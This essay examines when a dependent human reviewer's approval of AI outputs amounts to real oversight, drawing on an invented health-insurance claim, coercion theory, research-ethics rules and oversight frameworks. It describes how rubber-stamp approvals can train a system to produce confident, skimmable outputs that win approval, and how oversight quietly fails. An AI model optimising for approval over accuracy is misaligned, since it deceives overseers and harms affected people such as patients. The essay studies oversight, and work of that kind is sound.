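# When approval from a dependent human counts as real oversight of an AI system

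## How people approve what AI systems do, and what they depend on

Many organisations let an AI system propose a decision or an action but require a person to approve it before it goes ahead. Engineers and lawmakers call this design a human in the loop. An approval is a person's recorded agreement that others may use the system's output or that the system may carry out its action. Insurers, employers, welfare agencies and software companies all use the design, and legislators increasingly demand it. They usually justify it as oversight, which here means checking that can detect a system's errors and stop or correct them. But the reviewer, the person who has to approve, often works for the organisation that wants the output, and sometimes can no longer do or check the work without the system. Both facts affect whether an approval is a real check or only a record that someone was present.

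### One claim, from recommendation to letter

In an invented case, a nurse reviews claims for a health insurer. She must review 80 files in an eight-hour shift, which leaves six minutes for each. A hospital requests two more weeks of inpatient rehabilitation for a 71-year-old man who has had a stroke. The AI system shows her a half-page summary of his file and recommends denying the request on the grounds that he can continue his exercises at home. She can click "Approve", which accepts the recommendation and denies the request, or "Override", which opens a form.

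On one page of the 240-page file, a physiotherapist has noted that the man fell twice last week and lives alone, up three flights of stairs. The summary mentions neither fact. The nurse would see at once that they matter, but finding them would take her about 14 minutes and filling in the override form another ten, and she could get through four files in that time. The form requires a written clinical reason, and a copy goes to her manager, who brings up her override rate at every appraisal. She reads the summary, which is fluent and looks complete, and clicks "approve" at 10:42.

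The insurer sends the denial letter that afternoon. The man goes home on Friday, falls on the stairs on Sunday and returns to hospital with a broken hip. When his daughter complains, the insurer replies that a qualified nurse reviewed and approved the decision, and cites the log as proof. In the spring, the company that sells the system retrains it on a year of such logs, counting every approved recommendation as correct. The log entry for 10:42 would look much the same if the nurse had known the file thoroughly and agreed with the whole summary.

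The man is the affected person, meaning the one the decision is about, and he has no part in the approval. A refusal is the nurse's decision to withhold approval, for instance by passing the file to a doctor. In an override, she refuses and replaces the system's decision with her own, two more weeks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a similar division in Amazon's tool for building AI agents (systems that carry out several steps on their own), which has one setting in which a user simply confirms a proposed action and another in which the user can change it first. The refusal cost is what the reviewer personally loses by refusing. For the nurse, it is 24 minutes, a shortfall of four files against her quota and a mark against her at the appraisal.

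### Four things an approval may do

The single click in that story served several purposes. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) listed nine reasons why policymakers might want a person inside an automated decision, from correcting errors to preserving jobs, and observed that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) traced the idea of a human in the loop to three practices. In aviation the human is there to prevent harm, in debates about autonomous weapons the human authorises a consequential act, and in machine learning people's responses are used for further training. Based on these two accounts, an approval may check the output, authorise the action, assign responsibility for the result, or supply training data.

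To check an AI system's recommendation, the reviewer has to compare it with something else before she clicks to approve it, such as the file, the patient, or her own knowledge of strokes. The other purposes of approval require only the click.

Examples of people authorising actions without checking them are easy to find in software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about AI agents and files, found 31 in which the approval prompt did not give users enough information to judge the action. Such prompts show a command but not its effects, which users need to know. A request to run a file named setup.py looks routine, but a user who agrees to it permits whatever code the file contains. The permission is real, because the computer then runs the code, even though the user has examined only the file name.

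People can also be held responsible for decisions they did not check. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly answer for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. They contrast this with the "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a person who takes the blame for an outcome without any real ability to change it. The nurse falls between the two. She had formal power and the necessary judgement, but she lacked time, and the summary did not give her the information she needed. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader argues that a signature identifies who was accountable, but not who shaped the decision. In the nurse's case, the system made much of the choice when it left two falls out of its half-page summary.

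When approvals are used as training data, approving without checking does further damage. The vendor in the example has trained its system to treat a summary without the physiotherapist's note as a good one. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired reviewers approve quickly, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and retraining then favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They expect this risk but have not measured it. The loop can happen without bad intent from anyone.

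A human's approval may reassure people even when the human has checked nothing. Crootof and colleagues call this the "stand-in" role, in which the human's presence serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. They suspect that many humans in the loop now play this role, though they give no count.

### Dependence on the employer and dependence on the system

A competent person may approve what she has not checked partly for psychological reasons. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, can affect people who have nothing to lose by refusing. The reviewer's circumstances are a separate factor, and they involve two kinds of dependence that are easy to confuse.

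Employment dependence is the reviewer's need for pay, work or good standing from the organisation that wants the approval. Even a reviewer who understands the work perfectly can be dependent in this way. McClune (2026), in the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, describes senior staff who lost their jobs to pay for AI and then came back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune does not say how many there are. Such a contractor can tell when an output is wrong, but also knows how easily a contract ends. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewers may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. The fear is reasonable, because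 a reviewer who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame alone, while one who wrongly approves can point to the system's recommendation, and any blame usually comes later, if at all.

Whether paid reviewers oversee a system well depends on which answer their employer rewards, and the refusal cost is a way of describing that. Pay itself can support oversight, and the EDPS counts stable contracts and fair wages among the conditions for doing it well. If an insurer promoted nurses for catching bad denials, they would be just as dependent on it, but they would have a good reason to open the file.

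Reliance on the system means that the reviewer cannot do or check the work without it. This can happen outside a job. Someone who uses a coding agent to build a chess club's website in a programming language they cannot read may refuse any step without losing money, but they have no grounds for refusing one step over another. Experts can end up in a milder form of the same position. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on AI slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

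Making refusal less damaging would help only the contractor, and training would help only the chess club.

The two dependences combine when managers set workloads on the assumption that staff will use the AI. Suppose the nurse read 24 files a day, at 20 minutes each, before the insurer bought its system. Management then raised the quota to 80 because it expected the summaries to replace most of the reading. The nurse is as skilled as before, but the new quota leaves her six minutes per file. She cannot check a 240-page file in that time, so she now relies on the system to get through her working day. If she went back to her old way of reading, she would finish only 24 of the 80 files and face discipline.

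Over time, people may come to rely on the system for more than saving time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee fast, high-volume systems may lose the skill and knowledge they need to judge the outputs, and that oversight can fail unnoticed long before anything visibly breaks. A nurse who has read summaries for five years will find it harder to write the clinical reason on the override form, so she will refuse less often and read still fewer files. Bader similarly observes that when managers must defend every departure from the system's recommendation, oversight becomes ceremonial. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. A lower quota would act on both dependences at once, which is also why it is expensive.

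### Where people must approve

Health insurance is a realistic setting for the example. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from a US health policy organisation, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states in which 84% used AI or machine learning. That figure covers many tasks, including disease management programmes, so it is not the share of insurers whose denials begin with an AI recommendation. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In Medicaid's managed care plans, for people on low incomes, the decision to deny must be made by someone with appropriate expertise. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) counted seven new state laws by July, including a Colorado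 act that requires companies to disclose the reviewer's qualifications and whether a human has to approve a denial. The rules mostly leave open how much reviewing the human must do. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz remarked in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the state bills he had seen require a person to sign off without specifying what that means.

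The newest rule on personnel decisions is California's Senate Bill 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office had described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). The law forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The person who corroborates a dismissal will ordinarily be paid by the employer that wants it.

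In an older case from public benefits, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, as Crootof and colleagues recount. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, 44% were wrong. The lower error rate suggests that human review helped, although the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. Still, it is hard to call the review a strong check when nearly half of the reviewed accusations were wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

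*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, by agents that outside customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which is a looser standard than a person approving each action. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. The numbers are estimates because Anthropic's own model classified the calls with a limited view of the customers' systems.

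They may also be out of date. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The company found that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026, it changed the default on its individual and team plans so that an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Meanwhile, legislators are writing routine human approval into law in other fields.

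### What an approval is evidence of

Regulators, the patient's daughter and the engineers who retrain the system all see the same log entry, and they would like to infer from it that the recommendation was sound. Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong. If the nurse approves everything, an approved recommendation is still wrong one time in ten, so her approval gives them no evidence that it is sound. If she approves 98% of the sound recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones, the chance that an approved one is wrong falls only to about 9.3%. If she instead approves 30% of the wrong ones, it falls to about 3.3%. These numbers are invented, but in general an approval is evidence that an output is right only to the extent that the reviewer would have been more likely to refuse a wrong output than a right one.

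Whether she would have refused depends partly on her character and attention, and heavily on whether she could have found the error and borne the consequences of acting on it. The log doesn't record whether she could have done either. What must be true of a reviewer's situation before anyone else can learn something from her approval?

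## When consent given by a dependent person is valid

Philosophers and lawyers have long asked when consent is valid. A person consents by waiving a claim of their own, such as the claim not to be cut open by a surgeon, which makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong them. A patient who signs a consent form under threat has not waived that claim. Pressure might invalidate a reviewer's approval of an AI system's actions in the same way.

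Suppose the insurer in the earlier example also uses an agency nurse, whose manager assigns shifts a week at a time. At four o'clock the nurse has 20 files left, and the system recommends denying every request. He wants to send one of them, from a woman who needs a second month of home nursing, to a doctor. The manager tells him to approve all 20 denials by six or lose Thursday's shift, which pays $300. He approves them. Philosophers have at least three ways of deciding whether he was free to refuse, and they lead to different answers.

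### Threats and baselines

*Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by Kiener, traces the modern debate about coercion to an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline against which to judge "worse" and "better". Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, the course of events one would normally expect, from a moral baseline, the course that morality requires. The two usually agree, but they differ in his example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer by the statistical baseline but a threat by the moral one, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick chose between the baselines by which course of events the recipient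 prefers, and so concluded that the owner is threatening the slave.

Under the statistical baseline, the manager's words are a threat if the agency nurse works every Thursday. If his shifts are irregular and the manager had no plan to call him in, the same words are an offer of a day's work. Awkwardly, the less secure the job, the harder it is to find a threat by this test.

The moral baseline does better. Kiener contrasts an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Philosophers who hold that coercion must involve a wrongful proposal count only the demand for sex as coercive. The agency nurse has a duty to review the files, and his manager may hold him to it. But he has no duty to reach a particular answer, and a duty to review makes little sense unless he may refuse approval, so the manager was not just telling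 him to do his job. Some of these philosophers would object even if the insurer owed him no shifts, because the manager used shifts she may lawfully withhold to demand an answer she has no right to demand. They object for the same reason to a blackmailer who threatens to report a real crime.

Alan Wertheimer added a further condition in 1987. On his "two-pronged" theory, a person is coerced only if they are also morally entitled to give in. Kiener illustrates this with someone who may be entitled to damage a car to save their own arm, but not to kill a person to save their flowers. The agency nurse stands to lose $300, while the woman stands to lose a month of nursing. It is hard to argue that he is entitled to protect his pay at her expense, so by Wertheimer's test he may not have been coerced, even though his manager acted wrongly. If the manager had threatened his whole livelihood, the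 answer would be less clear.

People use the idea of coercion to condemn the person applying pressure, to excuse the person under pressure, and to invalidate consent. Kiener reports that some theorists, including Mitchell Berman, think each purpose needs its own standard, so the same threat can meet one standard and fail another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer himself thought several baselines were useful, with the choice depending on what is at issue. The insurer and the patient's family need to decide whether to believe an approval, which is a different purpose that these standards were not designed for.

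Other philosophers reject the moral baseline, which led Nozick to hold that a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation is not coerced, because the capitalists who offer the job are acting within their rights. In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) argued that even an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the other from being better off. It would then matter whether the nurse's contract bars him from working for other insurers. Joel Feinberg went further and thought it enough that the person has no acceptable alternative, whoever is to blame. Such accounts fit many ordinary judgements about pressure, but Kiener notes that their defenders often admit the accounts cannot directly explain when coercion cancels consent.

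### Having enough to choose from

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy, the condition of someone who largely shapes their own life, requires an adequate range of options as well as freedom from coercion and manipulation. He describes a man who has fallen into a pit, where he has enough to eat but can decide only such things as when to sleep or whether to scratch his ear. He also describes a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so that every decision she makes is about staying alive. Raz considers neither of them autonomous, even though nobody is threatening the man and the woman's choices are momentous.

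An agency nurse with no savings and rent due on Friday is somewhat like the woman on the island. A nurse with three agencies calling her could ignore the same threat. Two reviewers can therefore hear the same words from a manager and leave identical log entries, yet differ greatly in how free they were to refuse.

Raz was writing about whole lives, but the same question applies to a screen. The agency nurse can click "Approve" or open the override form. At ten to six, with files still unread, he has no way to report that he hasn't checked them. A "Not checked" button would let him do so and would cost the insurer little, although the insurer may not want that answer on record.

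Philosophers disagree about how many options are enough. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that the conditions for an adequate set of options are considerably more demanding than philosophers usually assume, and that there is no plausible case for providing everyone with such a set. If he is right, a rule that accepted consent only from people with adequate options would disqualify a large part of the population.

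### Power that nobody uses

Now suppose the manager says nothing, but she assigns the shifts and can see everyone's override rate. The nurse approves all 20 files because he knows this. The manager has made no threat or offer, so there is nothing to measure against a baseline.

Philip Pettit's account of domination in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) covers this case. He holds that a person is dominated in a choice when someone else can interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker speak at election time. The worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission. By Pettit's test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The protection need not be absolute, since trivial penalties may not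 matter and social norms can restrain the powerful as well as law can.

Elizabeth Anderson applies a similar idea to firms. In *When the Market Was “Left”* and the lecture that follows it, she calls most modern workplaces private governments, meaning that superiors can give orders and punish disobedience while treating their reasons as none of the workers' business. Under employment at will, the default in the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for any reason or none, apart from a few exceptions such as discrimination and union activity. Anderson's list of sanctions also includes cutting pay, assigning too few hours, increasing the pace of work and setting someone up to fail. It covers a lost Thursday shift and, in effect, a quota of 80 files.

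Defenders of employers' authority reply that the worker's right to quit matches the employer's right to fire, as Anderson reports in a later *Preface*. She answers in the lectures that quitting often hurts the worker more than being fired would, since workers who quit in the United States usually forfeit unemployment insurance, and that most people who leave one private government have to join another. Arnold, in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, thinks employers would still dominate workers even with strong competition for workers and an unconditional income, because the pressure to maximise profits often forces employers to act against workers' interests.

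Domination describes the silent manager well, but it concerns power, and a reviewer's behavior depends on what he believes. Pettit accepts that people can be dominated without knowing it, and that a free person may be timid and an unfree one defiant. A nurse who doesn't know that his manager reads the override rates will refuse as readily as if she didn't read them, while one who wrongly believes that she reads them will hold back. Pettit's rival Niko Kolodny prefers the concept of subordination, which exists only where the people involved register the difference in power, for instance when the weaker one submits out of fear. Subordination is probably more useful for predicting what reviewers will approve, though Pettit better explains what is wrong with the nurse's position.

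### How research ethics treats dependent people

Medical researchers have had to develop procedures for consent because they often seek it from people who are in no position to refuse. The standard American statement is the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979 and the US health department republishes as *Read the Belmont Report*. It divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally makes to obtain another's compliance. Undue influence is the offer of an excessive or improper reward, or some other overture, for the same purpose. An ordinary inducement can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. The commission thought unjustifiable pressure most likely when someone in authority urges a course of action, especially if that person can impose sanctions. It also acknowledged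 that nobody can say precisely where persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

In these terms, "approve or lose the shift" is coercion, a large bonus for every approved file is probably undue influence, and a manager leaning over the desk to say that these are usually fine falls somewhere on the continuum. The other two elements of consent, information and comprehension, apply to the second kind of dependence. Someone who relies on the system because they cannot read the code, or cannot get through the file in time, may lack either one even if nobody is pressuring them.

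The commission did not rule out consent by dependent people. It saw research on prisoners as a dilemma, since respect for persons seems to require both letting them volunteer and protecting them from pressures that would lead them to volunteer for things they would otherwise refuse. US regulations deal with this by setting conditions. A board that reviews research on prisoners must include a prisoner or someone able to represent prisoners. The benefits of taking part must not be so great, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a prisoner's judgement of the risks. Parole boards may not take participation into account, and researchers must tell prisoners this beforehand.

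Federal rules require studies to include additional safeguards for people who are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. This general requirement covers students and employees, who have no separate set of rules. A university might let students earn the same course credit by writing an essay, and keep the lecturer from learning who took part until marks are submitted. A company might have someone other than their line manager recruit its staff.

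Under these rules, the prisoner is still in prison and the student still needs the marks, but their answers no longer affect the things they depend on. An insurer could do the same by hiding override rates from whoever assigns the shifts. The commission also warned against repeatedly choosing research subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate, and it wanted researchers to justify involving vulnerable groups at all. An insurer would violate the same principle if it gave its most doubtful denials to agency staff because those staff seldom refuse.

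### Why an approval is different from consent

If the agency nurse freely agrees to let the insurer record his screen, his consent may settle the matter, because the privacy he gives up is his own. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can often agree freely. But the claim to home nursing belongs to the woman, and he cannot waive it for her. If he approved the denial out of boredom, with nobody pressing him, he acted freely by every account above, yet she still loses her month of care.

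All 20 recommendations may also have been sound. In that case, the approvals the nurse gave under threat were correct, and he was the only person wronged. But nobody could learn this from the log, because he would have clicked "Approve" whether or not the recommendations were sound.

Not all pressure has that effect, so when judging an approval, the direction of the pressure can matter more than its strength. A manager's threat to take shifts away from anyone who approved without opening the file would push reviewers to look, as would promoting people for catching bad denials.

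Conversely, pressure too weak to raise doubts about consent can still make a reviewer's approvals much less reliable. Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer under no pressure approves 30 of those along with 882 of the 900 sound ones. About 3.3% of her approvals are then mistaken. Now suppose the insurer pays her a bonus of two dollars for each file she approves. Hardly anyone would call this coercion, and for a salaried nurse it is barely undue influence. But it could lead her to approve when she is unsure, which is when her judgement matters most. If she then refuses only 35% of the wrong recommendations, and nothing else changes, the share of mistaken approvals roughly doubles, to 6.9%.

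Consent has to be free because its point is to let people decide what happens to them, whereas an approval has to be free mainly so that other people can rely on it. They can do so only if the reviewer's answer depends on what is in the file and not on what the organisation wants. Adding reviewers may therefore not help. If ten nurses reviewing for the insurer all fear the same manager, they will all give the answer she wants.

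The reviewer's freedom still matters in itself when an organisation uses the approval to assign responsibility. A reviewer who gave in to a serious threat deserves less blame than one who did not bother to look, and Wertheimer's question of whether the person was entitled to give in is the right one for judging that blame. The agency nurse also has grounds to complain about his manager, even if every patient was treated correctly.

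### Pilots, auditors and doctors

A serious objection to worrying about dependence at all is that nearly everyone who approves things for a living needs the money. An airline pays the captain who accepts an aircraft as fit to fly, a company pays the auditor who signs off its accounts, and a hospital pays the doctor who writes the prescription. If Anderson is right, most American workers live under private government, so if domination invalidated approvals, passengers could not rely on the captain's approval of the aircraft. Dependence may even help, because people who need their jobs have more reason to be careful than volunteers with nothing to lose. Disqualifying only the most dependent people would not solve this, since a young pilot with large training debts may need her salary more than a nurse who is close to retirement.

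I​t follows that employment dependence alone cannot disqualify a reviewer. But pilots, auditors and doctors do not work under pay and discipline alone.

Dependent professionals such as airline captains hold licences that a public authority or professional body grants and can take away. A captain who accepts an unsafe aircraft to please her airline risks losing her licence, and with it her work at every other airline, so self-interest can give her more reason to refuse than to comply. Licensing also tests whether pilots have come to rely too heavily on their equipment. They return regularly to the simulator to show an examiner that they can cope when equipment fails, and an employer's confidence in them cannot replace that test.

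Some professionals owe duties to people outside the organisation that pays them. A doctor owes them to the patient, and the auditor of a listed company reports to its shareholders, although the company pays the bill. The audit arrangement failed badly at Enron, an energy company. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress required listed companies to put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring and paying the auditor. The auditor still depends on the fee, but the managers whose accounts it examines no longer control that fee.

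Finally, the law protects some of their refusals. US aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority on operating the aircraft, and a federal statute forbids airlines to punish staff for reporting safety violations. Anderson argues that legal limits on an employer's power to punish refusal make workers freer, and here they also benefit passengers. The protection is imperfect, and licensed aircraft engineers have still come under pressure to sign. *Ethics of Employment-at-Will* argues that public measures can also reduce the domination that critics fear without abolishing employment at will. Health insurance that did not depend on the job, for instance, would make losing a shift less frightening.

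These arrangements are probably only part of the explanation. The captain is on the aircraft, and a doctor's patients come back when the treatment fails, whereas a claims reviewer seldom learns what happened to the claimants. Passengers also trust pilots because planes rarely crash, which is evidence about results but little evidence about anyone's freedom.

The nurse who approved the stroke patient's denial also had a licence. But the stroke patient was not her patient in the usual sense, and her refusals went directly to the manager who appraised her. If the override forms went instead to a doctor with no say in her appraisal, and the time she spent on them counted towards her quota, she could refuse with little harm to herself, even though she would need her salary as much as before.

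## What makes an approval count as oversight

A reviewer who can safely refuse may still approve bad outputs because she cannot tell which ones are bad or does not care to find out. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) tried to list everything she would need to oversee a system effectively. They took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argued that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action available to her would avert it, she knows about both the risk and the action, she is in a state to carry out the action, and she wants to.

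They call these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The nurse who approved the stroke patient's denial met some of them.

A reviewer has causal power when their actions can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody acts on the reviewer's decisions. An option can also be real but unattractive, like halting a whole production line. The nurse's override form was a real option because filling it in would have given the man his two weeks, but it would have taken her 24 minutes. If her manager had routinely reversed overrides, filling in the form would not have protected anyone.

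Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to notice a risk and know what to do about it. Despite knowing plenty about strokes, the nurse did not know that this patient had fallen twice. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. A reviewer may lack it after barely sleeping, or when the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions are the wish to do the job properly and the willingness to make the effort. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system might meet the other three conditions and use them to make the results worse.

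All four come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, since that depends on what the system does and whom it could hurt.

### Where dependence does its damage

Reliance on the system mainly damages epistemic access. The person who uses a coding agent to build a chess club's website in a programming language he cannot read cannot spot a bad step. He also loses some causal power, because he can stop the agent but cannot write the code himself.

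Depending on an employer mainly affects a reviewer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let an output stand if they doubt they could explain overriding it. They also describe a manager whose duty to keep a hiring system fair may conflict with the duty to invite only the best candidates to interview. An employer can weaken the other conditions too. For example, a quota of 80 files a day limits what a nurse can know about each one, even if her intentions are good.

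Threats are harder to classify. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how attackers might exploit oversight, counts a threat as damage to self-control, because someone else is then directing the reviewer. It puts poor working conditions under intentions, because they reduce motivation. The agency nurse who stood to lose a $300 shift doesn't fit neatly into either category. He could still have clicked "Override", but he decided not to.

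The choice of label affects who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and that an effective overseer also has fitting intentions. If the threat took away the agency nurse's self-control, he was not responsible for the denials. If it only gave him a bad reason to approve them, he was a poor overseer but still responsible. The second reading fits Wertheimer's test, under which losing one shift probably did not entitle him to give in.

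The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had one. They may have known just as much, but a reviewer who feels that nothing she does matters has little reason to read the file before approving it.

Even willing reviewers can find the work discouraging. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of 82 test answers. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clearer idea of their role, some insight into how the system had reached its marks, a way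 to contribute something of their own, and other reviewers to talk to. These were small exercises, but they suggest that an employer can undermine a reviewer's good intentions without threatening her.

### What the organisation has to supply

The four conditions describe a person. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, start from them but pay more attention to the organisation around that person, including the time it allows, the authority it grants and how it divides responsibility. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They say the ability to step in depends partly on the person's willingness, the effort involved, and any financial cost or damage to reputation. They also warn that productivity targets may reward fast acceptance.

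Their main addition is to split oversight into layers. The claims nurse works in the real-time layer, where people correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases over time and can redesign the system or the work around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. Someone in the insurer's systemic layer could have compared a sample of summaries with the full files and found that the summaries left out falls, even if no nurse had reported it. They could also have seen overrides drop when the quota rose.

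Extra layers of oversight bring their own problems. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, they found that two people could both be formally in charge and neither might take responsibility. They tried the framework in four fields as a way of documenting who does what, but this does not show that organisations that adopt it catch more errors. If the manager who set the nurse's quota also ran the systemic layer, she would be checking the effects of her own decision.

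Some arrangements meet so few of the conditions that the person hardly counts as a reviewer. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls these "quasi-automation", meaning automated systems that include a human as a rubber stamp. One of his examples is software that picks out airline passengers for police to search. Officers may in theory ignore its suggestions, but the police also use the searches to test the software, and skipping one spoils the test. Wagner thinks it very unlikely that officers ever skip one. They are also held personally responsible for mistakes, while the software's developers are not. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know these systems, so his account is plausible but thinly documented. The time pressure at borders is better documented. The EU's border agency found that guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller.

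Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation:

- The person has little time for each decision.
- She lacks the qualifications for the task.
- She carries much of the legal liability if the system fails.
- She gets little support with work that is stressful or disturbing.
- She has to adapt to the system more than it adapts to her.
- She lacks relevant information.
- She has no authority to change the decision, or hardly ever uses it.

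The claims nurse's case shows the signs about time and information. The last sign, rare disagreement with the system, is the least reliable, because a good reviewer would also rarely disagree with a very accurate system.

### Who answers for the errors

Elish, who helped coin the term "liability sponge", later described a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong.

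*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies that produced the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

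Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies are meant to give. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions, which is harder than making them. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that a human would review.

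For the same reason, Green opposes requiring reviewers to disagree more often. He says that if officials trust a system so little that they want many overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green's case against reviewers is strongest where they have the same information as the system. Sometimes they know more, or could find out more, as the claims nurse could have from the physiotherapist's note. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research overall as mixed. In Michigan, fraud accusations reviewed by a person were wrong less often than fully automated ones. But Green's argument about blame holds even if reviewers are good at their job. He writes that reliable oversight would still make agency leaders and vendors less accountable for what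 they chose to build and use.

Green wants institutions to take over much of the work that policies now give to individual reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that the proposed human oversight works. Johann Laux, a researcher at Oxford, accepts much of this but adds that overseers themselves may be incompetent or self-serving. He borrows the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, using elections, courts and the separation of powers to guard against officials with the same faults. For oversight, Laux proposes requiring evidence that overseers are competent, decisions by more than one person, and a right of appeal for the people affected. Auditors would rotate, so that they had less reason to please a client in order to be rehired.

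Laux admits that these measures have drawbacks. Auditors who rotate regularly have less time to learn how a system works, and groups can amplify their members' mistakes as well as correct them. He writes mainly about public institutions, but his approach would suit the insurer because it does not depend on each nurse acting on good intentions despite a quota. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make the related criticism that the EU's AI law concentrates on the companies that supply AI systems and does too little about design and context as causes of automation bias.

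Distrusting reviewers only when they disagree with the system can also backfire. If an insurer examined every override by its nurses but none of their approvals, the nurses would soon learn to agree with the system.

### When refusing is worth it

How likely a reviewer is to refuse depends on several downsides at once. The simple algebraic model below shows how they interact, but it is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

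Suppose a reviewer thinks an output is wrong with probability *q*. If she approves a wrong output, someone traces the error to her with probability *d*, and this costs her *L*, so approving costs her *qdL* on average. Refusing always costs her *c*, in extra work or a missed quota. It costs her a further *f* if the output was right after all, perhaps because her manager complains about the delay. On average, then, refusing costs her *c* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If she considers only her own costs, she refuses when approving would cost more, which means when

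*q* > (*c* + *f*) / (*dL* + *f*).

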